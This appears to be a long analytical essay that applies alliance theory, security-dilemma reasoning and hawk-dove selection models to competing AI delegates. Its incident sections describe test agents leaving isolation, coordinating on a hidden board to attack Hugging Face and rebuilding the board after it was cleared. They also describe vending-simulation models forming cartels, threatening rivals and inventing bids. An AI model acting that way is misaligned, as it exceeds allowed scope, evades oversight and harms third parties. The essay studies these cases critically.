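A well-known puzzle shows how much a weak party can gain by not attacking. Suppose the three delegates take turns, in the order Ada's, Ben's, Cleo's, until only one still works. On its turn, a delegate may try to disable one rival or do nothing. Ada's delegate succeeds one time in three, Ben's two times in three, and Cleo's every time. Each wants to be the last one left.

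If Ada's delegate does nothing, Ben's will attack Cleo's, because Cleo's would otherwise disable Ben's, its more dangerous rival, on the next turn. Two times in three this succeeds, and Ada's delegate then has the first shot in a duel with Ben's. Its chance *x* of winning that duel satisfies x = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)x, so x = 3/7. If Ben's delegate misses, Cleo's disables it, and Ada's gets one shot at Cleo's. Its overall chance of surviving is

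(2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63, or about 40%.

If Ada's delegate attacks Cleo's and succeeds, Ben's shoots first in the duel that follows, and Ada's has only a 1/7 chance of winning. If it misses, its chance is 25/63, the same as if it had done nothing. Its overall chance is therefore (1/3)(1/7) + (2/3)(25/63) = 59/189, or 31%. Attacking Ben's lowers this to (2/3)(25/63) = 50/189, or 26%, because success leaves Ada's facing Cleo's, which shoots next and never misses.

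So the weakest delegate does best by holding fire. It then has a better chance than Ben (38%) or Cleo (22%), because the two stronger delegates treat each other as the main danger. But this result depends heavily on the rules.

| Rules | Ada's delegate survives if it holds fire | If it attacks Cleo's |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40% | 31% |
| All three act at the same moment in each round | 67% | 78% |
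| Ben's and Cleo's have a binding pact not to attack each other | 0% | 5% |
| Whoever disables a rival gains its accuracy, if better | 33% | 33% |

When all three act at once, the two stronger delegates shoot at each other anyway, so Ada's delegate loses nothing by helping to eliminate Cleo's. If the stronger two make a pact, Ada's is their only target. If the winner of a fight takes the loser's resources, waiting for the others to fight no longer leaves Ada's with a weaker opponent. These changes are plausible for delegates, which can act within milliseconds of each other, sign agreements and seize computing power.

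The puzzle also assumes greed. If all three were security-seeking and knew it, they could all hold fire for ever.

### Two poles or many

Waltz thought a *bipolar* system, with two great powers, was safer than a *multipolar* one, with several. Two great powers rely mainly on their own efforts, so losing an ally matters less to them, and neither can leave a third power to deal with the other. With several powers, none can be sure who will fight on which side, and an aggressor may wrongly expect the others to stay out. Waltz accepted that two powers would overreact to each other, but he thought this was less dangerous than miscalculation among several.

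Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer had argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). Three powers form three pairs, while six form 15, so a rival on one issue is more likely to be a partner on another. The two also reasoned that a quarrel needs some minimum share of a government's attention to escalate, and a government with five rivals can give each only a fifth of its attention, compared with half if it has two. Deutsch and Singer conceded that multipolar systems may not last, since powers that disappear need not be replaced.

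There are too few historical cases to settle the dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but nuclear weapons may explain that better than bipolarity does. Dale Copeland, a critic of Waltz, points to earlier two-power rivalries that ended in major wars, such as Athens against Sparta and Rome against Carthage.

The argument about attention is weaker for delegates, because Ada could run a separate copy to watch each rival. Waltz's worry is harder to remove, because although a computer can easily list the roughly one million coalitions that twenty delegates could form, the list does not show which ones would form.

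### Abandonment and entrapment

An alliance creates a security dilemma of its own. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder described two fears that every ally has: *abandonment*, in which a partner stays out when needed or changes sides, and *entrapment*, in which a partner drags the ally into a fight over interests it does not share. A firm promise makes the partner more loyal but also bolder, so reducing one danger tends to increase the other.

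Suppose Cleo's delegate has a 10% chance of attacking Ada's in a given year, and Ada loses 50 if Ben's delegate then fails to help. Under a loose pact, Ben's delegate fails to help 30% of the time, and Ada's delegate need not join fights that Ben's starts. Under a firm pact, Ben's delegate fails to help only 5% of the time, but it becomes more reckless, and each year there is a 12% chance that Ada's delegate must join one of its fights and lose 20.

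The expected annual loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.5 under the loose pact and 0.1 × 0.05 × 50 + 0.12 × 20 = 2.65 under the firm one. Ada should choose the firm pact only if the chance that Cleo's delegate attacks is above about 19%, unless the firm pact would itself deter an attack.

Snyder thought the dilemma was worse in multipolar systems, where allies have other partners to turn to. The dilemma also affects relations with the enemy. If Ada's delegate threatens Cleo's delegate to show its loyalty to Ben's, Cleo's delegate may take the threat as a sign of a coming attack.

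One remedy is to promise help only to an ally that did not start the fight. Germany's 1879 treaty with Austria-Hungary, for example, committed each to help the other if Russia attacked. How well such a promise works depends on how reliably the allies can find out who attacked first.

### Chain-ganging and 1914

Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that allies tend to follow one another into war when leaders think attack has the advantage, and to leave the fighting to others when leaders think defence does. If attack seems easy, an ally could be beaten before help arrives, so its partners must join at once. This is called *chain-ganging*, after prisoners chained together, who are all dragged down if one jumps off a cliff. If defence seems easy, each ally can let the others face the first attacks.

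"Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks" uses 1914 as its example of chain-ganging. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia for the murder of the heir to its throne, and Germany promised support, partly because it feared losing its only reliable great-power ally. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, so a quarrel in the Balkans led it to invade Belgium, which brought Britain into the war. In the 1930s, by contrast, leaders expected defence to prevail, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that others would contain Hitler.

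Critics doubt that alliances dragged any country into the First World War. The 1879 treaty did not oblige Germany to help Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and Germany had restrained its ally during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. If German leaders wanted war, as Fritz Fischer argued, the alliance did not drag them into it. Italy was allied with both countries but declared neutrality, then joined the Allies in 1915. Dominic Tierney, in a 2011 article, questioned whether chain-ganging causes wars to break out. States can refuse to follow an ally, even one they have promised to support, but a delegate whose promise runs as code may be unable to refuse.

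### Pacts that trigger automatically

Suppose 20 delegates agree that if any one of them reports an attack, all will retaliate automatically. Each has a 1% chance per month of reporting an attack that never happened. If their errors are independent, the chance that none makes this mistake in a month is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The chance that the pact starts a war by mistake is therefore 18% in a month and 91% in a year. A delegate that retaliated only for itself would have a 1% chance per month of doing so by mistake.

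| Arrangement for 20 delegates | Months in which a given delegate fights by mistake |
|---|---|
| Each retaliates only for itself | 1% |
| Four separate pacts of five | 4.9% |
| One pact of 20 | 18% |
| One pact of 20 that needs reports from two members | 1.7% |

Requiring a second report removes most of the danger, but an aggressor that quietly attacks one member may then escape retaliation. A second report also adds nothing if the delegates are copies that make the same errors.

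### Why alliances may keep shifting

Even without accidents, alliances may never settle into a lasting pattern. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, call a network of alliances stable if no country can be defeated by a rival and that rival's allies, no new alliance would make such a defeat possible, and dropping any existing alliance would leave both partners open to defeat. The third condition reflects the assumption that countries will not pay to maintain a useless alliance. With three or more countries, no network that contains any alliance meets all three conditions, however strength is distributed.

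Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve each have an AI delegate, and the delegates form a circle in which each is allied with its two neighbours. If Cleo's delegate also allies with Eve's, it can lead the delegates of Ben, Dan and Eve against Ada's, even though Ben's and Eve's are the only allies Ada's has. Ada's delegate is safe from this only if it can hold off the other four alone. But then it doesn't need its alliances, and it would drop one to save the resources needed to maintain it.

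A world with no alliances is stable only if every country could hold off any two others together. Stability can also depend on which countries may fight together. If attackers must all be allied with one another, and attack has the advantage, stable networks can exist among many equally strong countries, because each has more reason to keep its allies.

Trade gives countries a reason to keep alliances that they do not need for defence, and a reason not to destroy their partners. In a simplified version of their model with equal countries, Jackson and Nei find that peace can last if a country would gain less from conquest than it would lose in trade, and if defenders have some advantage. When each country has four trading partners, that advantage must be large enough that attackers need at least 1.67 times the defenders' strength to win. The minimum falls to 1.22 times with ten partners each.

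The historical record fits this. Countries averaged 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from about 70% to 95%. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90% after 1960, while trade grew rapidly. But Jackson and Nei caution that this doesn't prove trade caused the peace, since wealth, technology and the number of democracies also changed.

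The model without trade also assumes that countries attack whenever they can win, which makes them all greedy. Among security-seeking delegates, a coalition that could defeat Ada's might not want to. The result matters to these delegates mainly because they cannot be sure who is greedy. The result also requires every alliance to take some effort or resources to maintain, however little, because a delegate that can keep a pact without either has no reason to drop it.

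### When pacts take seconds

States usually need months to negotiate an alliance, and their rivals can often see it coming, but delegates could agree on one in seconds. If Cleo's delegate began to attack Ada's, a dozen others could join the defence before the attack finished, and that prospect might deter Cleo's delegate from attacking. But the others could join the attack just as quickly, so Ada's delegate would have to guard against coalitions that do not yet exist, as in the circle of five.

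Agreements made quickly are also easy to leave. Delegates could hold one another to a pact by placing deposits with a third party or by writing the promise into code that no member can change alone. This reduces the fear of abandonment but makes entrapment more likely, because the code may commit Ada's delegate to a fight that Ada would have refused.

When many delegates run on the same model, they may act as a bloc without any agreement to do so. If 15 of 20 share a model, the other five may fear that the 15 will take the same side in any dispute, and may form a coalition that alarms the 15 in turn. The system might then be bipolar when delegates are grouped by model, even though the number of principals would suggest that it is multipolar.

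Agents that share a model are also more likely to all respond or all stay out. Suppose five bystanders could each stop an aggressor, and each has a 50% chance of leaving it to the others. All five stay out about 3% of the time if they decide independently, but half the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to break into practice software, and some of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

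METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Over 90% joined the attack, though some perhaps only briefly. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed that a way in worked, then rose rapidly. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

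This is good evidence that agents joined after others did, but weaker evidence that the others' example was the cause. An AI system sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, and it listed an assignment from another agent or a division of labour as a reason for 25, and helping their peers for 21. The categories overlap, and METR did not check them carefully. Learning that the attack worked would also have tempted an agent that knew nothing about what the others were doing.

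About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, so many may have made the same choice for the same reasons. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation essay by Anderson, describes the strength of the agents' influence on one another as "not yet clear". Most of the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them more willing to follow others. A better test would be to tell some agents about the working method without revealing that anyone had used it, then compare how many attacked.

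The agents also did not attack out of fear, since Hugging Face did not threaten them. The case is therefore evidence about how attacks gather support, not about why they begin. It also fits badly with buck-passing, in which agents leave the risky work to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. This may be because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's investigation did not cover the effects of training. The investigation also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents made errors.

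The agents could also restrain one another. When one asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But in a different case, an agent announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Delegates that make decisions together would need to allow much longer before doing anything irreversible, or their principals would have no chance to object.

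## Whether competition selects for aggressive or restrained agents

A delegate that loses a fight may never run again, while one that makes its principal rich may soon be copied. If this happens often enough, the typical delegate could become more aggressive or more restrained even though no individual delegate changes its behaviour. Biologists call this *selection*, and they use a simple game to work out where it leads.

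### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), they treated ways of fighting as strategies that spread if they lead to more offspring. The best-known game from this work has two strategies. When two animals want the same prize, a *hawk* fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a *dove* makes a show of strength but leaves if the other attacks. Winning the prize adds V to an animal's payoff, an injury subtracts C, and two hawks are equally likely to win.

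| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | (V − C)/2 | V |
| A dove earns | 0 | V/2 |

If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2. Whichever strategy earns more will spread, so when C is larger than V, the population settles where the two are equal:

p = V/C.

With a prize of 2 and a loss of 10 from injury, the stable share of hawks is 20%. If 10% are hawks, a hawk earns 1.4 and a dove 0.9, so hawks multiply. If 30% are hawks, a hawk earns 0.2 and a dove 0.7, so hawks decline. At 20%, both earn 0.8, which is less than the 1 that each would earn if all were doves.

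Suppose a delegate can end a fight with one disabling strike, and the loser is locked out for a day instead of spending weeks in a ruinous battle. If this cuts C to 1, a hawk earns 0.5 against another hawk, while a dove would earn nothing against one. Hawks then do better in any population and take over. The game has changed from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone ends up with 0.5.

A disabling strike can also help hawks when it does lasting damage. In the basic game, doves always retreat unharmed, but a real delegate may lose its accounts before it can retreat. If a hawk inflicts a loss of D on each dove it meets, the stable share of hawks rises to V/(C − 2D). With C still at 10, a loss of 3 raises the share from 20% to 50%, and a loss of 4 raises it to 100%.

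Backups protect less reliably against selection for aggression than against attacks driven by fear, because they also reduce what hawks lose when defeated. If backups cut a dove's loss when attacked (D) from 3 to 1 but also cut the loss from a lost fight (C) from 10 to 4, hawks go from half the population to all of it. If backups also lower the reward for attacking (V) to 0.5, the share of hawks drops to 25%.

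Selection depends on what a delegate does, whatever its motive, so a security-seeking delegate that attacks out of fear counts as a hawk, just like one that attacks out of greed.

### Agents that only fight back

A *retaliator* behaves like a dove until someone attacks it and then fights like a hawk. In a population of retaliators, everyone earns 1. A lone hawk must fight every time, so it earns −4 when fights do a lot of harm and 0.5 when they do little. Both are less than 1, so retaliators can keep hawks out even where doves cannot. Maynard Smith and Price also found that a retaliating strategy did well in their computer simulations.

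Retaliators can lose their protection against hawks without any attack. As long as nobody starts a fight, doves earn just as much as retaliators, so their numbers may drift upwards by chance. Hawks can return once doves exceed 83% of the population if fights do a lot of damage, or a third if they do little.

A retaliator must also be able to fight back after being attacked first. Suppose it can do so with probability *s*, and the hawk otherwise takes the prize unopposed. When fights are very damaging, a hawk's expected payoff is 2 − 6*s*, so retaliators keep hawks out if *s* is above 17%. When fights do little damage, *s* must be above 67%. Second-strike capability therefore affects which kinds of delegate last, as well as whether a particular rival decides to attack.

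### What replaces birth and death

AI agents do not breed, but principals choose among products, developers retrain models, and successful agents may get more copies while defeated ones disappear.

Principals reward profit, whether it comes from aggression or restraint. If Ben hears that Ada made money when her delegate locked out a competitor, he may buy the same product. If the attack brought her a lawsuit, he will probably prefer a more restrained one. But he may never hear about other people's losses, and in that case his choice will not take them into account.

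Developers reward whatever their training measures, so an agent trained to finish with the largest bank balance may learn to take money from others as well as to earn it. Unlike Ada, a large developer has a reason to discourage fights. If it supplies 80% of all delegates, about 80% of the rivals its agents attack belong to its own customers, and those fights waste its customers' money. A developer with 2% of the market has almost no such reason.

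Copying and deletion reward winning most directly, especially if the winner seizes the loser's computing power and uses it to run another copy of itself. A platform could counter this by deleting agents that attack, but this would favour agents that attack undetected as well as those that don't attack. Anderson argues that culling groups of rogue agents will favour the most persistent and covert ones. His example comes from the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI cleared the agents' message board without realising what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. One rebuilt board is weak evidence of a trend, but the argument is sound wherever inspectors miss many rogue agents.

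### Tournaments between companies' models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which AI models and simple programs competed for survival. Pairs of agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. Each agent scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. After all the agents had played one another, the more successful kinds gained copies and the less successful kinds lost copies. Each tournament had five such phases, and the models made about 32,000 decisions across all seven tournaments.

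The table shows the five tournaments with the more advanced models, which were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and, in the last row, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The first four tournaments had 24 agents each and the last had 20.

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Gemini copies, first to last phase | OpenAI copies, first to last phase | Most numerous at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
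| 10% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 | A program that infers its opponent's strategy (7) |
| 25% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | All equal |
| 75% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 | Gemini (16) |
| 10%, with a random player always present | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 | The inferring program and a forgiving retaliator (4 each) |
| 10%, three companies' models | 4 to 6 | 4 to 3 | Gemini and the inferring program (6 each) |

Claude went from 4 copies to 5 in the last tournament. It was the most forgiving of the three models, cooperating 63% of the time immediately after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Gemini. The older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, neither gained nor lost copies.

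The two companies' models differed most when matches were short. When the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, both Gemini and OpenAI's model cooperated more than three-quarters of the time. When it was 75%, Gemini cooperated 2% of the time and OpenAI's model 96%, and all copies of OpenAI's model were gone by the third phase. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its opponent's last move, was also gone by then. The only survivors were Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

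Retaliators can keep defectors out only if a match has at most a 50% chance of ending after each round. In a population of retaliators, a cooperator earns 3 in every round, while a constant defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. If the chance of ending is 10%, matches last ten rounds on average, so cooperating earns an average of 30 and defecting earns 14. If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns an average of 4 and defecting earns 5.3.

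A disabling strike between delegates is similar to ending the match, because the victim cannot respond in a later round. Short matches are therefore a better guide than long ones to what selection might do when delegates can permanently disable each other.

The results are a weaker guide to how each company's current models would behave. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a gain of one or two copies may be luck. The models were also small and are now old. A later OpenAI model, however, showed similar restraint in Payne's simulated nuclear crises until it faced a deadline.

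### Larger populations and newer models

In an early study of selection among language models, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) used a game in which players know how others have behaved and decide whether to give to them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

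Zúñiga Bolívar applied the method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) to newer models and found a different order, with GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. Populations of 12 agents then evolved until all the agents in each population had the same attitude.

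When the three attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the aggressive one in none. Even when 8 of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive agents took over in only 12% to 65% of runs, depending on the combination. If selection had made no difference, they would have taken over in 67%.

Mistakes removed much of this advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite, populations that started with an aggressive majority became wholly aggressive in 52% to 77% of runs. Accidental attacks set retaliators against each other, much as false alarms could do with delegates. For all four models tested, asking the model to criticise and improve its own strategies also narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative agents' payoffs. More capable agents might therefore use aggression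 more successfully.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users choosing AI agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each user's agent came from one of three model families and had instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. In groups of 4 or 64, the agents played games that involved paying into a common fund, preventing a shared disaster, or sparing a shared resource. Users tended to copy the model and instructions of others who had earned more. The table shows the final share of public-spirited agents, with the group's earnings in brackets, scaled from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

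| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% (65%) | 11% (4%) |
| Shared disaster | 18% (57%) | 9% (23%) |
| Shared resource | 56% (91%) | 19% (15%) |

In small groups, some public-spirited agents happened to play only with one another and earned enough for others to copy them. This rarely happened in groups of 64. The agents also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not retaliate against a particular defector. That may be why selfishness did better here than in the two-player games, where every retaliator knows whom to punish. Competition among delegates that can hide who made an attack would be more like the large-group games than the two-player ones.

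An agent's instructions can also affect how well it competes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection among their three kinds of Kimi K2 agent in a game where players collect coins and can take coins meant for each other. Agents told simply to earn as much as possible spread from almost any starting mixture, at the expense of both the cooperative agents and those encouraged to deceive. Openly hostile instructions may therefore be less successful than instructions to maximize earnings.

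No agent in these simulations could permanently disable another. The simulations measure whether selection favours cheating, and agents that cheat are not always willing to attack.

### What training did in a simulated market

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs instructs each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

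Some versions of Claude took this very literally. Futurism reports that Claude formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it months later. Anderson adds threats against rivals and refusals to pay refunds. (A cartel is a kind of truce among sellers, so it is poor evidence that a model would attack a rival, but the threats are more worrying.)

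According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed the behaviour on training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, but the model still formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs of another business simulation, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Anderson's claim that the behaviour disappeared is therefore too strong. A later model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies.

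The change had drawbacks. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high. Some of its other failures, such as leaving its machine mostly empty, were unrelated to being too trusting. But if the same training teaches a model both to resist fraud and to exploit others, a developer that wants a capable agent may unintentionally get an aggressive one.

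TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record score while inventing suppliers' bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. A principal who looked only at the scores would choose it over Opus 4.8. Ada would do better with an agent closer to a retaliator, which refuses to pay swindlers but does not swindle anyone. She could not distinguish between the two kinds of agent using a benchmark that measures only money.

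### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to produce selfish AI. Natural selection occurs when agents differ, new agents resemble the ones they came from, and some traits lead to more copies than others. AI agents meet all three conditions. An agent is selfish, in the biological sense used here, if it spreads at others' expense, whatever it wants. Hendrycks expects companies and armies that hold back for safety to lose ground to those that do not, which would weaken people's control over which agents survive.

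One reply is that people and laws do the selecting. Breeders made dogs much gentler than wolves by choosing which ones had puppies. Developers can test, retrain or withdraw a model, which gives them far more control over it than a breeder has over a litter. Anthropic selected against aggression in this way when it dropped part of Claude's training despite the value of the skills that part taught.

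But people can select only for what they notice and care about, and the vending results suggest that they may have to give up profit to get restraint. The reply is strongest where attackers pay for the harm they do. In the game with low-damage fights, hawks can't invade a population of doves if the expected fine per attack is above 1, or half the value of the prize. At a fine of 0.75, hawks end up as half the population, and at 0.5 or less they take over.

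Nobody can impose such a fine under anarchy, so Hendrycks's argument is stronger there. Principals and developers could still choose restrained agents, but each would gain by choosing an aggressive agent while the others chose restrained ones, unless the agents themselves punished aggressors.

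## Peace without a sovereign

Norway and Sweden have no government above them, yet neither prepares for war with the other. Hobbes's premises imply that each should be looking for a chance to strike first. Other groups of states and tribes have kept the peace for generations under anarchy because their members stopped seeing one another as a threat. Peace can last even among parties that distrust each other, if none of them would gain by attacking.

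### What a security community is

In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues defined a *security community* as a group whose members have a "real assurance" that they will settle their disputes without physically fighting. The members of an *amalgamated* community merge under a common government, as the American states did, while those of a *pluralistic* community stay independent. Only the pluralistic kind is evidence against Hobbes, because an amalgamated community has a sovereign. As Kupchan explains in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), Deutsch found that pluralistic communities are easier to create and preserve because their members keep more of their autonomy.

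Deutsch thought a pluralistic community requires compatible values, responsiveness to one another's needs, and predictable conduct. Ada's and Ben's delegates would meet these conditions if both ruled out disabling a competitor, each adjusted its plans when the other reported a problem, and each knew what the other would do about a late payment.

States can go a long time without war and still not form a community. Brazil and Argentina last fought in the 1820s, but Kupchan dates their reconciliation to the 1980s. Better signs of a community are undefended borders, the absence of war plans, and a calm reaction when a neighbour spends more on its army. For delegates, the equivalents would be deleting the passwords they hold to each other's accounts and reacting calmly to a rival's upgrade.

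Deutsch also expected members to identify partly with one another's interests, and even a little of this makes fear much less likely to cause a strike. In the starting case used earlier, a delegate should strike if it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. Now suppose Ada's delegate values gains to Ben's delegate a quarter as much as its own. Peace is then worth 12.5 to it, striking a peaceful rival 8, a mutual fight 3.75, and being struck 2. The threshold rises to 72%, or to 93% if it values those gains half as much as its own.

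### How communities form

Deutsch believed that contact builds communities, so he measured them by counting trade, migration, tourism and other exchanges. Adler and Barnett revived his idea in *Security Communities* (1998) but thought these counts missed the relationships behind the exchanges. Delegates would make the counts even less useful, since two bitter rivals could exchange a million messages a day.

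Adler and Barnett describe three tiers. First, something, often a common threat, pushes states together. Then frequent dealings and shared institutions change how the states see one another, usually with a powerful member leading. Finally, the members come to trust each other, share an identity, and expect to settle any dispute peacefully.

Alexander Wendt had laid the basis for this account in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), which argued that anarchy has no fixed logic. Two states that meet for the first time have no history that makes them enemies. Wendt pointed out that people would not automatically expect an attack if aliens made contact. One state makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and over many rounds they teach each other to be rivals or friends.

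The obvious reply is that a single predator can force everyone else to act as predators too, as in several models of Hobbes's argument. Wendt accepted that this can happen when the predator appears early. But if it appears after the others have learned to trust each other, they may treat an attack on one as an attack on all. On this view, delegates' first few months of dealing with each other could matter more than how many of them are greedy.

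Kupchan objects that Wendt's later work does little to explain how states get from one kind of anarchy to another. In Kupchan's own account, the process starts when a state with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them out of fear and weakness. The other state responds with restraint, and trust and a shared identity develop only later. This account is more convincing than one that starts with friendship, but the process works only if the state that receives the first concession is not greedy.

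### The Nordic countries and North America

The Nordic countries have not fought each other since 1815, although wars were common in the region before then. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905 without fighting. Finland and Sweden later settled a dispute over the Åland Islands through mediation, and the islands are still demilitarised.

Norway and Sweden were not yet a mature security community when they made peace in 1905. Both had troops near the border, and the settlement required Norway to dismantle fortresses there and both countries to accept a neutral zone. These terms resemble Jervis's remedies because they made a sudden attack harder. The two countries seem to have stopped needing such precautions only after relying on them.

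The United States and Canada also took decades to form a community, which Sean Shore traces from 1871 to 1940 in a chapter of Adler and Barnett's book. In the 1930s, American officers still had a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Canada's weakness may explain why it never attacked the United States, but not why the United States gave up the idea of attacking Canada.

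### A comparison of 16 peace systems

A few famous cases of peace between societies could be exceptions. In *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for every well-documented *peace system*, a cluster of neighbouring societies that do not make war on each other. They found 16, ranging from bands of foragers to the European Union. For comparison, they drew 30 other societies at random from a standard worldwide sample of 186.

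The researchers scored each case from 1 (none) to 4 (strong or many) on features that might promote peace. They then trained a program to tell the two groups apart and measured how much each feature helped it. The table gives the average scores for the five most helpful features. The importance scores for all 13 features the program used add up to about 1.

| Feature | Peace systems | Other societies | Importance |
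|---|---|---|---|
| Norms against war | 3.70 | 2.75 | 0.213 |
| Peace rituals | 3.02 | 2.32 | 0.110 |
| Values opposed to war | 3.64 | 2.92 | 0.095 |
| Dependence on each other for security | 2.84 | 2.32 | 0.094 |
| Institutions above the members | 2.91 | 2.47 | 0.080 |

Peace systems also had a stronger common identity and closer economic ties. The difference in institutions above the members was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence that peace needs no sovereign, because the peace systems included Switzerland and the United States since 1865, which have national governments, and a comparison with only 16 cases could easily miss a real difference.

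The result for norms also needs caution. Anthropologists who describe a people without wars are likely to mention its norms against war, and those norms may have developed from a peace that began for other reasons. A feature can also help a program sort societies without causing peace.

In the histories, Fry and colleagues note, fear of outsiders often started the process, as fear of Austria did in Italy. A common identity usually took much longer to develop, and trade mostly flourished after peace had begun. The five nations of the Iroquois Confederacy, in what is now New York State, hardly traded with each other while they were at war, but traded more and more once they had made peace. In the sample, only the founders of the European Union clearly used trade to create peace. So although trade greatly reduced first strikes in the rocket game, it may do more to preserve a peace than to start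 one.

A common enemy is an awkward basis for peace, because members of a security community renounce force only against each other. Ada's and Ben's delegates might make peace with each other by uniting against Cleo's, but Cleo's delegate would then face a greater threat.

### The protector behind the peace

The German journalist Josef Joffe made the main objection to these hopeful accounts in *Europe's American Pacifier* (1984). In his view, Western Europeans stopped fearing each other after 1945 because the United States protected them all. France could accept German rearmament because American troops would protect it from any future German threat. With no need to arm against each other, the Europeans could safely integrate their economies. If Joffe was right, the community resulted from American protection and might not survive without it. Realists generally attribute long periods of peace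 to a dominant power, alliances or deterrence, and expect those periods to end.

American forces have stayed in Europe, so nobody has tested what would happen without them. Deutsch also thought that a strong state usually leads the process of building peace, so he and Joffe disagree mainly about whether the peace can last after its protector leaves.

The best evidence that peace doesn't require a protector comes from groups that lived peacefully without one. In the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, ten self-governing tribes that speak languages from four language groups trade, intermarry and hold ceremonies together, and they teach their children that aggression is immoral. They were already at peace when anthropologists first described them, so nobody knows how the peace began. The Iroquois nations fought one another constantly before they formed their confederacy, which lasted over 300 years.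 Their Council of Chiefs made decisions by discussion and consensus, and no outside power kept them from fighting.

South America is a weaker example. Adler and Barnett point to its century of fairly peaceful relations, which began before Europe's, but Kupchan thinks relations there were usually tense. These cases show that peace can last without a protector, but not that large modern states, or delegates that can disable each other in a second, could stay at peace without one.

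A protector also has less power than a sovereign. America protected France and Germany without governing them. Likewise, a cloud provider could guarantee Ada's and Ben's accounts for their first year without gaining any power to tell them what to do. Neither delegate would then have to collect passwords for its own safety.

### Making attack unprofitable

Peace doesn't require friendship if potential attackers expect to lose. People who work in computer security often say that attackers have the advantage because they need to succeed only once. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in 1984, the Irish Republican Army made the same point by telling her that she would need to be lucky always. Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to monitor AI hardware, argues in a 2026 LessWrong essay that societies can reverse this advantage and put the attacker in a dilemma.

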